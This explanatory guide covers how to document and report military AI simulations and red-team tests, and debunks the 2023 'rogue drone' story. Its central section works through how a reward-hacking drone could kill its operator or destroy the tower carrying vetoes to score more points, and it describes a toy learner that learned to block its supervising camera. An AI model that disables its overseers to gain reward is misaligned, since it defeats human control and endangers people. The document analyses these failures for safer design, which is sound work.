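# Simulation and red-team results on military AI: how to document, verify and report them before publication

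## What counts as a simulation of a military AI system, and who runs one?

A military AI system is a weapon, vehicle or planning tool in which software makes some of the decisions that a person would otherwise make. Armed forces and manufacturers test such systems before anyone relies on them. They do much of this testing in simulations, where they can fire missiles without expense or injury. The public usually hears about the result in a sentence or two. If an officer tells a conference, "In a simulation, the AI drone attacked a decoy," the sentence could describe very different events. Some colleagues may have talked through what such a drone might do, or officers may have moved counters across a map while an umpire ruled that the decoy had worked. A computer may have simulated ten thousand drones flying over a valley, or a real aircraft may have crossed a desert range while a computer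 fed its sensors signals from a simulated missile battery.

The conversation among colleagues differs from everything else on that list because no system ran. It was a thought experiment, a scenario that people reason through in words without producing data. An executed run is one trial of a specified system in a specified setting, and it leaves a record, so anyone can ask which version of the software ran, when it ran, and what the log contains. Confusing the two can mislead many people. In 2023, news outlets reported a "rogue drone simulation" that the US Air Force said had never taken place.

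Official terms do little to prevent the confusion. Most public rules on the subject come from the US Department of Defense (DoD). Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War under an executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes the new name a secondary title without changing the legal one. The Pentagon has since urged Congress to put the change into law, according to *Pentagon urges Congress to enshrine Department of War name* (UA.News).

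DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines a simulation as "a method for implementing a model over time", where a model is a representation of a system that helps people predict how it will perform. The definition also includes military exercises and wargames as simulations "in the broadest sense". An officer can therefore correctly call a map exercise a simulation, though a listener might wrongly picture software flying a drone. A thought experiment falls outside even the broad definition because nobody runs a model.

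### From conversation to combat

One example of a military AI system is a drone whose software finds air-defence sites (missile launchers and their radars) in camera images. It has to tell a real launcher from an inflatable copy. People can study that ability in seven ways, listed here in rough order of how much of the situation is real.

| Kind of evidence | What is real | What is represented | Record |
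|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | The people reasoning | Drone, launcher, decoy, enemy | Notes or slides, if any |
| Tabletop wargame | Players and their decisions | The drone's behaviour, through rules or an umpire | Moves, rulings, players' reasons |
| All-computer simulation | Sometimes the drone's own software | Aircraft, camera, terrain, crew, enemy | Settings and a log for every run |
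| Simulation with people or hardware in the loop | An operator at a console, or the drone's onboard computer | Flight, scenery, enemy | Run logs, operator actions, reaction times |
| Mixed live and virtual exercise | Some aircraft and crews, radio links, weather | Other aircraft, missile sites | Flight data and simulation logs, matched in time |
| Live test | Drone, crew, test range, physical target | The enemy | Flight data, video, known target positions |
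| Operational use | Everything | Nothing | Mission logs and imagery, often with no confirmation of what the target was |

A thought experiment can show that a failure is conceivable and worth testing for, but not that it would happen or how often. Engineers have a disciplined version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends for autonomous systems. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Then they ask whether each command could do harm if it is not given, if it is given at all, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. For the drone's command "mark this as a target", the harmful cases include a real launcher left unmarked, a decoy marked, and a launcher marked after it has driven away. Finally, the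 analysts work out what could cause each case. One team did this for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network (software that learns from examples) before its flight tests. The analysis produces a list of things to test but doesn't estimate how often each failure would occur.

A tabletop wargame produces evidence about its players. It can show that commanders send in the drone without rechecking its targets, or that the opposing side scatters decoys near hospitals. It cannot show how accurately the drone identifies targets, because the rules or the umpire determine how many launchers the drone misidentifies.

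The same problem can occur in an all-computer simulation, where it is harder to see. Suppose programmers leave out the drone's real software and instead write in a 20% chance that the drone mistakes a decoy for a launcher. Ten thousand runs will then give an error rate close to 20%, which only repeats what the programmers assumed. Such a simulation can still answer other questions, such as how many drones a force would need given that error rate. If the simulation runs the real recognition software, as the DoD guidebook advises where practical, the error rate is a finding, but only about computer-drawn launchers, which may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones under trees.

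Simulation's great strength is the number of missions it can run. Simulations often run faster than real time and can cover conditions that would be too dangerous or expensive to test in the air. If the drone makes a disastrous mistake once in every thousand missions, thirty test flights would have about a 3% chance of catching it (1 − 0.999³⁰). Ten thousand simulated missions should turn it up around ten times, provided that the simulation reproduces whatever causes the mistake. Because that isn't guaranteed, the guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. The table therefore ranks only realism.

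Putting a person in the loop lets testers check whether an operator would notice the decoy before approving a strike, and how long that would take. Putting the onboard computer in the loop shows whether it can process images quickly enough. DoD calls a set-up "virtual" when real people operate simulated systems, "constructive" when the people are simulated as well, and "live" when real people operate real systems. But an operator in a simulator knows that nobody will die, and so may be more careless or relaxed than in war.

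Testers can also mix all three in one event. The real drone flies, a crew in a simulator flies a second one, and a computer simulates the missile batteries. This is a sensible way to test large or risky encounters, although the parts are technically difficult to connect and the simulated ones may be inaccurate. The results are also easy to misreport. If the launcher existed only as data sent to the drone, "The drone flew and found the launcher" is true but misleading, because the drone never had to recognize a physical launcher.

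In the DoD instruction, a "live test" covers a physical system or any of its components, so testing a camera on a workbench qualifies. Testers often load the software onto a substitute for the aircraft that troops will receive. The guidebook's examples range from a foam hobby aeroplane to the X-62A VISTA, a fighter that serves as a test aircraft. A live test exposes the system to real light, vibration, dust and radio interference, with a target whose identity the testers know. An operational test, the most demanding kind, requires equipment representative of what the forces will field, typical military users and realistic combat conditions. Testers rarely run many flights because they are expensive.

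In operational use, nothing is simulated and nobody controls the conditions. No one has recorded beforehand which launchers are inflatable decoys, and after a strike there may be nobody to inspect the wreckage. The evidence is fully realistic but often incomplete. It is also unavoidable. The guidebook argues for testing after fielding because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare.

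"The AI drone" in the officer's sentence is vague too. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model, which interprets and chooses; the agent, which is the model plus its memory, its tools and the program that runs them; and the deployed system, which includes the human operators and their organisation. They argue that test evidence comes from a specific version tested under specific conditions, and supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that the two match. An agent that keeps a memory may differ from the version tested a week earlier, even if nobody has announced a change. Their subject is AI that helps commanders plan and direct operations, and a drone's image recogniser with no memory would not drift in this way. But a good score for the recogniser alone would still not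 show how the drone and its operator perform together.

DoD's (2024) instruction on modelling defines three further terms for how far anyone has checked the simulation itself. Verification determines whether a simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. A simulator accredited for training drone crews therefore has no official standing as a measure of how often the drone misidentifies launchers. Testers also distinguish practice runs from runs for record, whose results they designate in advance as counting towards an official evaluation.

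### Red teaming

A red team is a group of people, or a program, whose job is to make a system fail. It can use any of the kinds of evidence above. Against the air-defence drone, a red team might list tricks on a whiteboard, play the enemy in a wargame, or let a program try thousands of decoy shapes in a simulation until one fools the recogniser. On a test range, it might park a physical inflatable launcher under a net. The DoD guidebook recommends simulated adversaries during development and dedicated red teams against systems already in service. It also says that assumptions about an adversary's behaviour may not match real threats.

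Someone who hears "a red team defeated the drone" therefore learns what the team was trying to do, but not what it did. Because the team was looking for failures, its success rate is not an estimate of how often the drone would fail on an ordinary mission.

### Who runs the tests, and what they stand to gain

Richard and colleagues distinguish between testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing generates data, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and the fielding decision also weighs need, cost and schedule. Different bodies do these jobs, and they do not all want the same result.

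The developer, usually a company, tests the system first and knows it best. Good results help the company win the contract. It welcomes alarming results early and in private, when problems are cheap to fix, but much less so in front of the customer. The DoD guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulators to keep evaluations separate from the developer's goals.

Within the government, a programme manager runs the purchase and is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. The manager also has to find the money and time for testing, so a serious fault found late means a delay that has to be explained to superiors. The pressure to avoid delay has grown recently. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes a November 2025 speech in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "Speed to delivery is now our organizing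 principle." The article also covers an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Staff of the Pentagon's independent test office warned the auditors that the armed services could use fast-track purchasing to sidestep legally required tests. The audit identified no faulty weapon that had reached troops unnoticed.

Each US military department has its own operational test agency, which reports to the head of the service, not to the programme. The contractor's employees may take part in operational tests only in roles they would also fill once the system is in use, so a company cannot send its best engineers just to keep a drone working during the test. Eric Mason, who took over the Navy's agency in June 2026, promised honest assessments "because our credibility depends on it", according to DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force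 hold Change of Office Ceremony*. The testers have little to gain from overrating a weapon that later fails, but they belong to the service that wants it.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads a test office that is independent of the military services. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, according to a letter from two members of Congress quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The office reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Because it justifies its existence by finding faults, any bias it has should be towards caution. Outsiders now have less chance to judge this, because the office removed its public reports from its website in 2026, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

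Academics and research institutes have no weapon to sell, but alarming results tend to bring them more attention than reassuring ones. Their larger handicap is that they can seldom run the military system itself and have to work with public models, stand-ins or documents. In June 2026, the department launched Agent Network, a project to have AI agents scan intelligence and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues took that promise as their starting point and had to rely on a review of 240 documented testing practices and a set of expert interviews to examine it.

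## How did a thought experiment come to be reported as an Air Force simulation in 2023?

The "rogue drone simulation" began as a few sentences in a conference talk. The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation, held a summit on air and space combat at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. One of the just under 70 speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He also commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing advanced drones. Listeners had good reason to believe someone in these roles if he described something an AI had done in a simulation.

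Hamilton was warning against relying too much on AI, which he called easy to trick and prone to unexpected strategies. His example was a drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Sometimes the operator said no, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

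### How the story spread

Robinson and Bridgewater, two editors at the society, wrote up the summit in a long article, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They introduced the drone with the words "one simulated test saw" and quoted Hamilton directly: "We were training it in simulation". So the word "simulation" came from the speaker, and the editors' "test" made it sound a little more official. They gave no date for the test and did not name the software, the simulator or the organisation that had run it. In the heading above the passage, they asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, had already arrived.

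News outlets picked up the passage on Thursday 1 June, about a week after the talk. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, opened its story by describing a simulated test "conducted by the U.S. Air Force", a sentence reproduced in Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test*. Robinson and Bridgewater had not written that the Air Force ran the test, though it was a natural inference from Hamilton's job and his use of "we". By the next day an Instagram video said that the drone "had a mind of its own". The Belarusian broadcaster СТВ (STV) got the story from a Russian news agency, which had got it from the Guardian. STV's version ended by assuring readers that nobody had been hurt, although no real drone had been involved.

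The Air Force denied the story that Thursday evening, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI in conflict*. Ann Stefanek, a spokesperson, told Business Insider that the department had run no such simulations. She added that Hamilton's comments seemed to have been "taken out of context" and were "meant to be anecdotal".

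Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* (2023) reported that Hamilton contacted the society's magazine on Friday 2 June and that the society added a notice to its article. According to the notice, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

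The American fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the story False on 5 June, in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023). Stefanek did not reply to PolitiFact, so the rating relied on the society's notice and Stefanek's statement to Business Insider. The British charity Full Fact did get a reply, but was more cautious. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), it acknowledged that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run. It concluded only that, now that the original source had backtracked, there was no evidence that the incident had happened as described.

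Full Fact's wording fits the evidence better. The only witness withdrew the story, which removes the reason to believe it but doesn't show that nobody ever ran such a simulation. Showing that would require searching the test records of the Air Force and its contractors.

### Misspoken or misunderstood?

Stefanek said Hamilton's remarks were taken out of context, which would mean that his full talk made it clear the drone was imaginary and that whoever shortened it was at fault. But Hamilton said he misspoke, which would mean the error was in his own words.

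The published quotation favours the second account. Hamilton described two rounds of training and placed them "in simulation", and his correction did not dispute the quotation's accuracy. *When AI goes rogue*, a post on the political blog Jabberwocking, pointed out that the first version repeatedly mentioned training and simulation, while the correction mentioned neither. Both accounts could be partly true. Speakers often tell a hypothetical story in the past tense to make it vivid, and Hamilton may have introduced this one with a phrase that the editors left out. A recording of the whole talk would settle the matter.

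Two weeks after the story broke, the Air Force offered a third explanation. A spokesperson blamed "inaccurate reporting" in a reply to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023), and did not arrange the interview with Hamilton that the outlet had requested. This explanation is the weakest of the three because, although Motherboard added a detail, the central mistake was already in the words Robinson and Bridgewater attributed to Hamilton.

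It is also unclear who thought of the scenario. The society's notice said it came from outside the military, but the summary line of *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) called it a thought experiment "from the service". Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told DefenseScoop that it was an example of the department "taking safety seriously", which would be odd if the idea came from outside. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, at first assumed Hamilton meant a group of people talking through a problem around a table. Full Fact could not find out where the scenario came from. Its origin matters because officers working through a scenario at Eglin might have had a particular drone in mind, whereas an outsider's story may have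 had nothing to do with any military system.

Before Hamilton's correction came out, The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* raised the possibility that there had been a real simulation. The outlet thought a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, especially one run entirely on a computer. It asked the test wing there and had received no answer when it published that update.

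The doubt was reasonable, but Hamilton's correction largely resolves it. He commanded the operations group within that wing, so he was much better placed than a spokesperson to know whether the test had happened, and he denied that it had. Hamilton and the Air Force both had an interest in ending the coverage, but none of the reports turned up a date, a software version or a second witness. A thought experiment is by far the most likely explanation, although the evidence for it is people's statements, not records that outsiders have examined.

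Hamilton kept his job and continued to speak publicly about AI. Airman, an Air Force magazine, published an interview with him, *At Altitude*, in January 2024 (Eddins, 2024). In the introduction, Eddins blamed the arts and social media for giving people the idea of machines that turn violently on their creators, and did not mention the London talk. On an aviation museum's podcast, Behind the Wings, Hamilton discussed how a "Hollywood bias" makes AI seem scarier than it is. According to the museum's summary, he described AI as software that has to follow narrow rules set by people. The drone in his story also followed such rules, and they were the source of the danger. A later interview, Davies's *Will AI replace fighter pilots*, has a chapter of nearly eight minutes titled "Thought Exercise Presentation", so he apparently still discusses the subject.

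### The question that would have stopped it

The error would have been easiest to catch after the talk, before the society's editors published the article. Robinson or Bridgewater could have asked Hamilton which software he ran and on what date, and he would have had to reply that there wasn't any. Asking whether it was a simulation would have been less useful, because the military uses that word broadly.

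Hamilton was reachable, since he contacted the magazine about a day after the story spread. A delegate could also have questioned him in London, where, according to Robinson and Bridgewater, the question sessions were pointed and extremely robust.

Later outlets could also have checked the story before publishing, though they had less time. The War Zone's reporter noticed that nobody knew when the test had taken place or what kind of simulated environment it had used, and asked the Air Force. These were the right questions, but the outlet published before it had the answers. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that he first wondered, "what actually happened?"

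The story's own details also cast doubt on whether the test took place. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval for a lethal strike could have attacked without it. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* asked more bluntly whether the operator had approved the attack on himself. These questions also bear on Hamilton's fallback position that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

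### Would killing the operator pay?

Hamilton's story describes reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives points for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Such software could learn to act against its operator, without any resentment, if its scoring rule gave it more points when the operator was absent. Simple arithmetic can show whether the rule in Hamilton's story does this.

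Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator will veto three of the strikes. A drone that obeys destroys seven sites and earns 7 points. A drone that kills the operator before the first veto can destroy all ten and earn 10 points, minus any penalty for the killing. If the penalty is 2, it scores 8 and still beats the obedient drone, but if the penalty is 4, it scores only 6. In general, killing the operator earns more points whenever the penalty is smaller than the value of the vetoed targets.

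The more strikes an operator vetoes, the less a fixed penalty protects them, because each veto lowers the score for obedience. If a more cautious operator vetoes five strikes, obedience earns only 5 points and killing the operator earns 6, so the penalty of 4 that was sufficient before is now too small.

If the trainers set a 100-point penalty for killing the operator but forget to penalize destroying the communications tower, killing the operator earns −90 points. Destroying the tower still earns 10, because the vetoes never arrive. The arithmetic therefore also supports the second half of Hamilton's story. The table compares four possible rules.

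| Rule | Obey the vetoes | Kill the operator first | Destroy the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per site, no penalties | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 100-point penalty for killing the operator | 7 | −90 | 10 |
| 100-point penalty for either attack | 7 | −90 | −90 |
| No penalties, but each site needs an explicit "yes" | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The third rule looks safe, but it covers only the two attacks that somebody thought of. If the drone could fly behind a hill where the radio signal does not reach, it would again earn 10 points. The fourth rule deals with the whole family of tricks at once. A drone that has lost contact with its operator receives no more approvals and so earns no more points, whatever caused the silence. (It would still have something to gain from forging a "yes", if it could.)

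### What the story leaves out

The fourth rule reveals an assumption in Hamilton's story, which makes sense only if the drone could strike without hearing from its operator. But Hamilton described an operator who would say yes to a strike, and Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the final "go/no go". If the drone had to wait for a "go", killing the operator would have left it with no one to authorize a strike.

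The veto also has to be enforced. If the drone can fire anyway without losing points, it can ignore the operator and collect all 10 points without attacking anyone. It has a motive to kill its operator only if the veto physically blocks the shot or if disobeying it loses enough points. So the story requires an odd combination of controls, strong enough to stop the drone from firing at a forbidden missile site but not from firing at its own operator. The War Zone asked why the programmers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible, for example by fencing off an area on the drone's map. With only a deduction, the drone could still attack if doing so gained it more points than it lost.

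Next, the simulation must represent the operator and the tower as things a missile can hit. A programmer who only wants to train a drone to find missile sites could represent the operator as a yes-or-no signal with no location. The drone could then never attack the operator, however much the scoring rule would reward it. The absence of attacks in that simulator would also provide no reassurance, because none were possible.

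Finally, the drone has to discover the attack during training. A program that learns purely by trial and error cannot learn to seek a reward it has never received. Suppose the drone chooses at random among five actions at each step, and reaching and striking the operator takes ten particular actions in a row. The drone will choose that sequence about once in ten million attempts (5¹⁰ is roughly 9.8 million). If each training mission allows one attempt, 100,000 missions have only about a 1% chance of including it. If the sequence is just five actions long, the odds are about 1 in 3,000 per attempt, and the drone will perform it by chance many times.

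### What happens when someone runs it

Nobody appears to have published a run of the drone scenario. The closest version that has been run is much simpler and several years older. *AI Risk Demos*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes a toy world that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015, a five-by-seven grid with six movable blocks. A learning program earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole. The designers want only one block in the hole, so a camera watches the bottom row and ends the run once one has gone in. The program can earn more by sliding a block in front of the camera and then pushing in several others.

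When Branwen put a standard trial-and-error learner into this world, it learned to block the camera after perhaps 100,000 trials. This is evidence for the core of Hamilton's argument. A very simple program with no understanding of cameras or supervision learned to disable its supervisor because the scoring rule rewarded it for doing so. But the designers had given it a camera it could block and a world small enough for it to find this strategy by chance.

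The essay also considers a version in which the program can squash a human supervisor, and what would change if the program could plan ahead. A planner searches through possible futures in an internal model of its world, so it could find the attack without ever having tried it. The one-in-ten-million figure above is therefore less reassuring, because it applies only to blind trial and error. If the internal model left out the supervisor's role, the program would find no benefit in the attack and would seem safe and useful. With a better model, the same program could suddenly attack the supervisor. More searching could have a similar effect. The essay suggests that a planner might usually find acceptable strategies with 1,000 search steps and harmful ones with 10,000.

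Scharre gave DefenseScoop a more familiar example, a program that learned to play Tetris. It did not play very well, but it learned to avoid losing by pausing the game just before the last brick fell. Scharre said learning programs often surprise people this way, by taking instructions literally or exploiting the scoring system. He added that this rarely involves some higher understanding that leads a program to turn on its controller.

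### How far "plausible" goes

Hamilton was therefore right that a drone will learn to attack its operator if its score depends only on the sites it destroys, a veto loses it points, silence counts as consent, the drone can attack the operator, and training finds the attack. A thought experiment can establish this kind of conditional possibility without a simulator, and it is useful to engineers because they can check or change each condition. For example, before anyone writes the training program, they could easily require an explicit "yes" for every strike.

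But "plausible" can also mean that something might well happen in the systems the Air Force is building, and the story is weak evidence for that. A thought experiment can't show whether the event ever happened or how often it would. The attack might emerge in one training run out of ten or one out of ten million. Nor can the story be applied to a named system such as the XQ-58A Valkyrie, one of the drones in use at Eglin at the time, unless someone checks whether that drone's software and controls meet the conditions. Running the experiment that Hamilton called unnecessary would have addressed those questions, provided that its record included the scoring rule and what the drone was able to attack.

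Shanahan told DefenseScoop that he did not think the events could have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. He and Hamilton disagreed less than it appears, because Hamilton was mostly talking about what a badly designed scoring rule rewards, while Shanahan was mostly talking about what the Pentagon would allow to reach the field. A weapons review might well stop such a drone from entering service, but it would not necessarily catch a bad rule in an early research simulation, which is where Hamilton set the story.

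Horowitz said the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department's ability to build safe AI. It shows that a senior tester was worrying about the right kind of failure, but it would be a reason for confidence in a particular drone only if somebody had then changed the design or tested for the problem. Neither Horowitz nor the Air Force pointed to a case where that had happened. The society's notice also went too far in describing the scenario as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". The story doesn't specify whether the drone needed permission to fire, so it gives no basis for calling any outcome likely.

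## What must be written down before, during and after a run?

A team that has really run a simulation can say which software it used and when, which Colonel Hamilton could not, but only if somebody recorded these details at the time. The US Department of Defense's general rulebook for operational tests, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), defines scientific rigour as including enough openness about a test for others to reproduce it and build on it.

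A gap in the record rarely involves a lie. More often it leaves room for a claim that is better than the evidence.

### Before the run

The team should first write down its question and how it will use the answer. Suppose it wants to know whether a drone that looks for missile launchers is ready for a first test flight, so it simulates forty missions over open desert in clear weather. If nobody records that purpose, someone can cite the result a year later as proof that the drone is ready for combat. Readers may also assume that "the drone found 95% of launchers" applies to launchers hidden under trees unless the team records the scenario.

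The scoring rule can mislead even more. Suppose the drone photographs 1,000 patches of ground, ten of which contain a launcher. Software that always answers "no launcher" is right 990 times, so its maker can advertise 99% accuracy even though the software never finds a launcher. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which adds rules for AI, therefore requires test strategies to include measures such as precision and recall alongside accuracy. Precision is the share of reported launchers that are real. Recall is the share of real launchers that the drone reports, which is zero in this example.

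Leaving out the number of runs makes a small trial sound like a large one. A drone that attacks a decoy in one mission out of ten will still complete three missions without a mistake 73% of the time, and its maker can then say it has never attacked a decoy.

The stopping rule matters because results go up and down by chance. Suppose a company tests a software pilot against an equally good human pilot in simulated dogfights. If the company commits to 99 fights, the software has an even chance of finishing ahead. If the company can instead stop as soon as the software takes the lead, there is about a 92% chance that this will happen within 99 fights, allowing the company to announce that AI beat a human pilot.

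Finally, the team has to designate its runs for record, the ones that count, before starting them. Engineers need practice runs to find bugs and adjust settings, and those shouldn't count against them. But if the runs for record aren't designated in advance, the team can report a lucky practice run as the official result or dismiss a bad official run as practice. If a drone handles decoys correctly in 80% of missions, a batch of ten missions has an 11% chance of a perfect score. A team that simulates twenty batches and publishes only the best has a 90% chance of getting a perfect score to report.

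The Pentagon uses the phrase "for record" more narrowly, for simulation results that replace operational or live-fire test data when officials decide whether to buy or field a weapon. The simulation must first have accreditation for that use, unless the Pentagon's operational test office waives the requirement.

The instruction lists the minimum contents of a plan: the purpose, the schedule and resources, the data needed and how the team will collect them, and the known limitations. The list has no stopping rule, so a team could meet the minimum and still stop when it liked the score. A dated plan helps only if nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. A team can later prove that the plan is unchanged if it records a cryptographic digest of it before the run.

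### During the run

An entry that says only "the drone" is too vague, because a software update can change how the drone behaves. A version number is better, and a hash is better still. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Space Training and Readiness Command is the part of the US Space Force that runs its training and test ranges. The command's instruction *Model Management* (2026) requires a hash for every AI software model in its catalogue, as well as the version of the simulated environment. Test plans must also declare the versions in use before an event starts. Without a record of the version tested, a company can quote last year's score for software it has since changed, or blame a failure on a version that was never in the test.

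The record must also include the instructions that the AI received. For software trained by reinforcement learning, these include the reward function, the rule for awarding points, which in Hamilton's story let the AI score more by killing its operator. Someone who leaves it out can report that an AI "turned on its operator" when its programmers had in effect rewarded it for doing so. A language model's prompts belong in the record too, because "the AI chose to escalate" means little if the prompt told it to win at any cost.

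Simulators use computer-generated random numbers for things like gusts of wind and sensor noise. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence, so the same seed, software and settings will usually replay the same run. If the seed wasn't recorded, a developer can call a crash an unrepeatable glitch and nobody can check. Recording the settings is just as important, because "The drone evaded enemy air defences" overstates the result if somebody had switched off the enemy's second radar.

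Human help is easy to forget once a mission has gone well. Suppose that a drone succeeds in 36 of 40 missions, but that a technician steered it away from a hill in six of those 36. The team could report a 90% success rate for an "autonomous" drone that succeeded by itself only 75% of the time. Full logs would reveal the technician's help, whereas a highlight video would leave it out and let viewers assume that the best mission was typical.

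### After the run

The team should list every run it started, including failed and aborted ones. If 50 missions produce 36 successes, four failures and ten aborted runs, the success rate is 90% of completed missions but only 72% of those started. The right figure depends on why the runs were aborted. A run that ended because the drone hit a hill is a failure, but one that ended because of a power cut isn't evidence about the drone. The team should therefore decide before it starts which kinds of aborted run it may exclude.

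Plans also change for good reasons. Under the Pentagon's instruction, the test lead must record and sign each revision, and for weapons that the operational test office oversees, that office must agree. If the test lead cannot reach the office's representatives in time, the event may go ahead, but the lead must report the change as soon as possible. If the team loses or fails to collect required data, the test is incomplete unless the office waives the requirement. Without a record of changes, a team can make a test easier halfway through and present it as the one it originally planned.

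The analysis code belongs in the record because a few lines can change the main result. If the program counts images instead of missions, one long observation of a single launcher can be counted as 500 correct identifications. The instruction provides for a data authentication group, which checks that the data are complete and accurate and investigates anomalies. The team must then mark the approved data, keep them apart from the rest and leave them unchanged.

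Someone also has to sign the result. Without a signature, people can claim vaguely that "the military found" something, and no one knows whom to ask about it.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known case of officials changing a wargame's rules during play involved no AI. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command tested a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations in a three-week exercise, Millennium Challenge. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites, according to an Army Times story excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing force. According to a later account in The Spokesman-Review, General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, said publicly that "this is free play" and that Van Riper had the opportunity to win.

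Van Riper took that opportunity. His force attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024). Even the number of ships lost is uncertain. The National Interest's *19 Warships, Including a Navy Aircraft Carrier, Were 'Sunk' in 10 Minutes* gives 19, but the notes to a podcast, The Tenth Man, list one carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships, a total of 16.

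The command then "refloated" the ships and limited the tactics that Van Riper could use. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts that controversy broke out when the opposing force learned that the results were scripted to ensure an American win. Officials nevertheless announced a success. According to Internet-in-a-Box's *Millennium Challenge 2002*, a spokesman, Captain John Carman, said the game had properly validated the major concepts and that recommendations on doctrine, training and procurement would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Dawn reported that officials also said the exercise had reminded troops that a wily attacker with little to lose still has an advantage.

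The command's official report became public only in 2012. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in it that officials had constrained free play to deliver an American victory. The Tenth Man's notes quote the report's wording as "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

Refloating the ships was defensible. Thousands of troops had gathered to train, and sending them home after a ten-minute defeat would have wasted most of the money. But the command should have recorded two runs. In the first, under free play, the American side lost. The second, under restrictions, could show whether the new communications worked, but not whether the concept would beat an enemy free to choose his own tactics. The command instead announced a single result, the scripted victory, which hid the earlier defeat.

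Another problem was in the official analysis plan, written before the exercise began. According to *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), a since-declassified secret report from Van Riper's side of the exercise, the plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. Even a disaster that forced the command to rewrite the concept would have counted as a success. That is a reasonable definition of a successful experiment, since people learn from disasters, but it means that the experiment's success was no evidence that the concept worked.

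The modern rule about signing revisions might not have helped, because it covers tests of systems the department is acquiring, not wargames about ideas.

### What the Pentagon requires for AI

DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, divides the examples that developers use to build and test an AI model into four sets. Its most important rule for record-keeping concerns these examples, which are mostly images for a drone that recognises launchers.

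| Set | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Lets developers check learning and adjust settings (unrelated to validating a simulator) | Yes |
| Test | Measures the finished model | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Measures how the model copes with new examples in realistic conditions | No |

Testers withhold the test images from developers, who could otherwise keep adjusting the model until its score on them rises, even if it gets no better at recognising launchers elsewhere. Without a record of who saw which images, a company can claim a score of 95% on "unseen" images that its engineers had studied for months.

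The manual forbids the independent set from sharing any example with the other three sets. This rule still allows nearly identical images in different sets, such as two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart. A careful record would therefore list which flights and places the images came from. It must also state which data are real and which are synthetic.

Training also usually involves random choices, so the same images can produce a different model each time. According to the manual, testers should take this into account. Suppose five training runs produce models with recall of 78%, 81%, 83%, 86% and 94%. The developer may sensibly choose the last model, but "our method achieves 94%" would overstate the result, because the average is 84% and the next retrained model could easily do worse. Some of the chosen model's lead may also be luck, which a fresh score on the independent images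 would help to reveal.

Test plans must include when and how often developers train the model, and whether they train it during the test. Testers must document unexpected behaviour, because otherwise a report of no anomalies may mean only that nobody recorded any.

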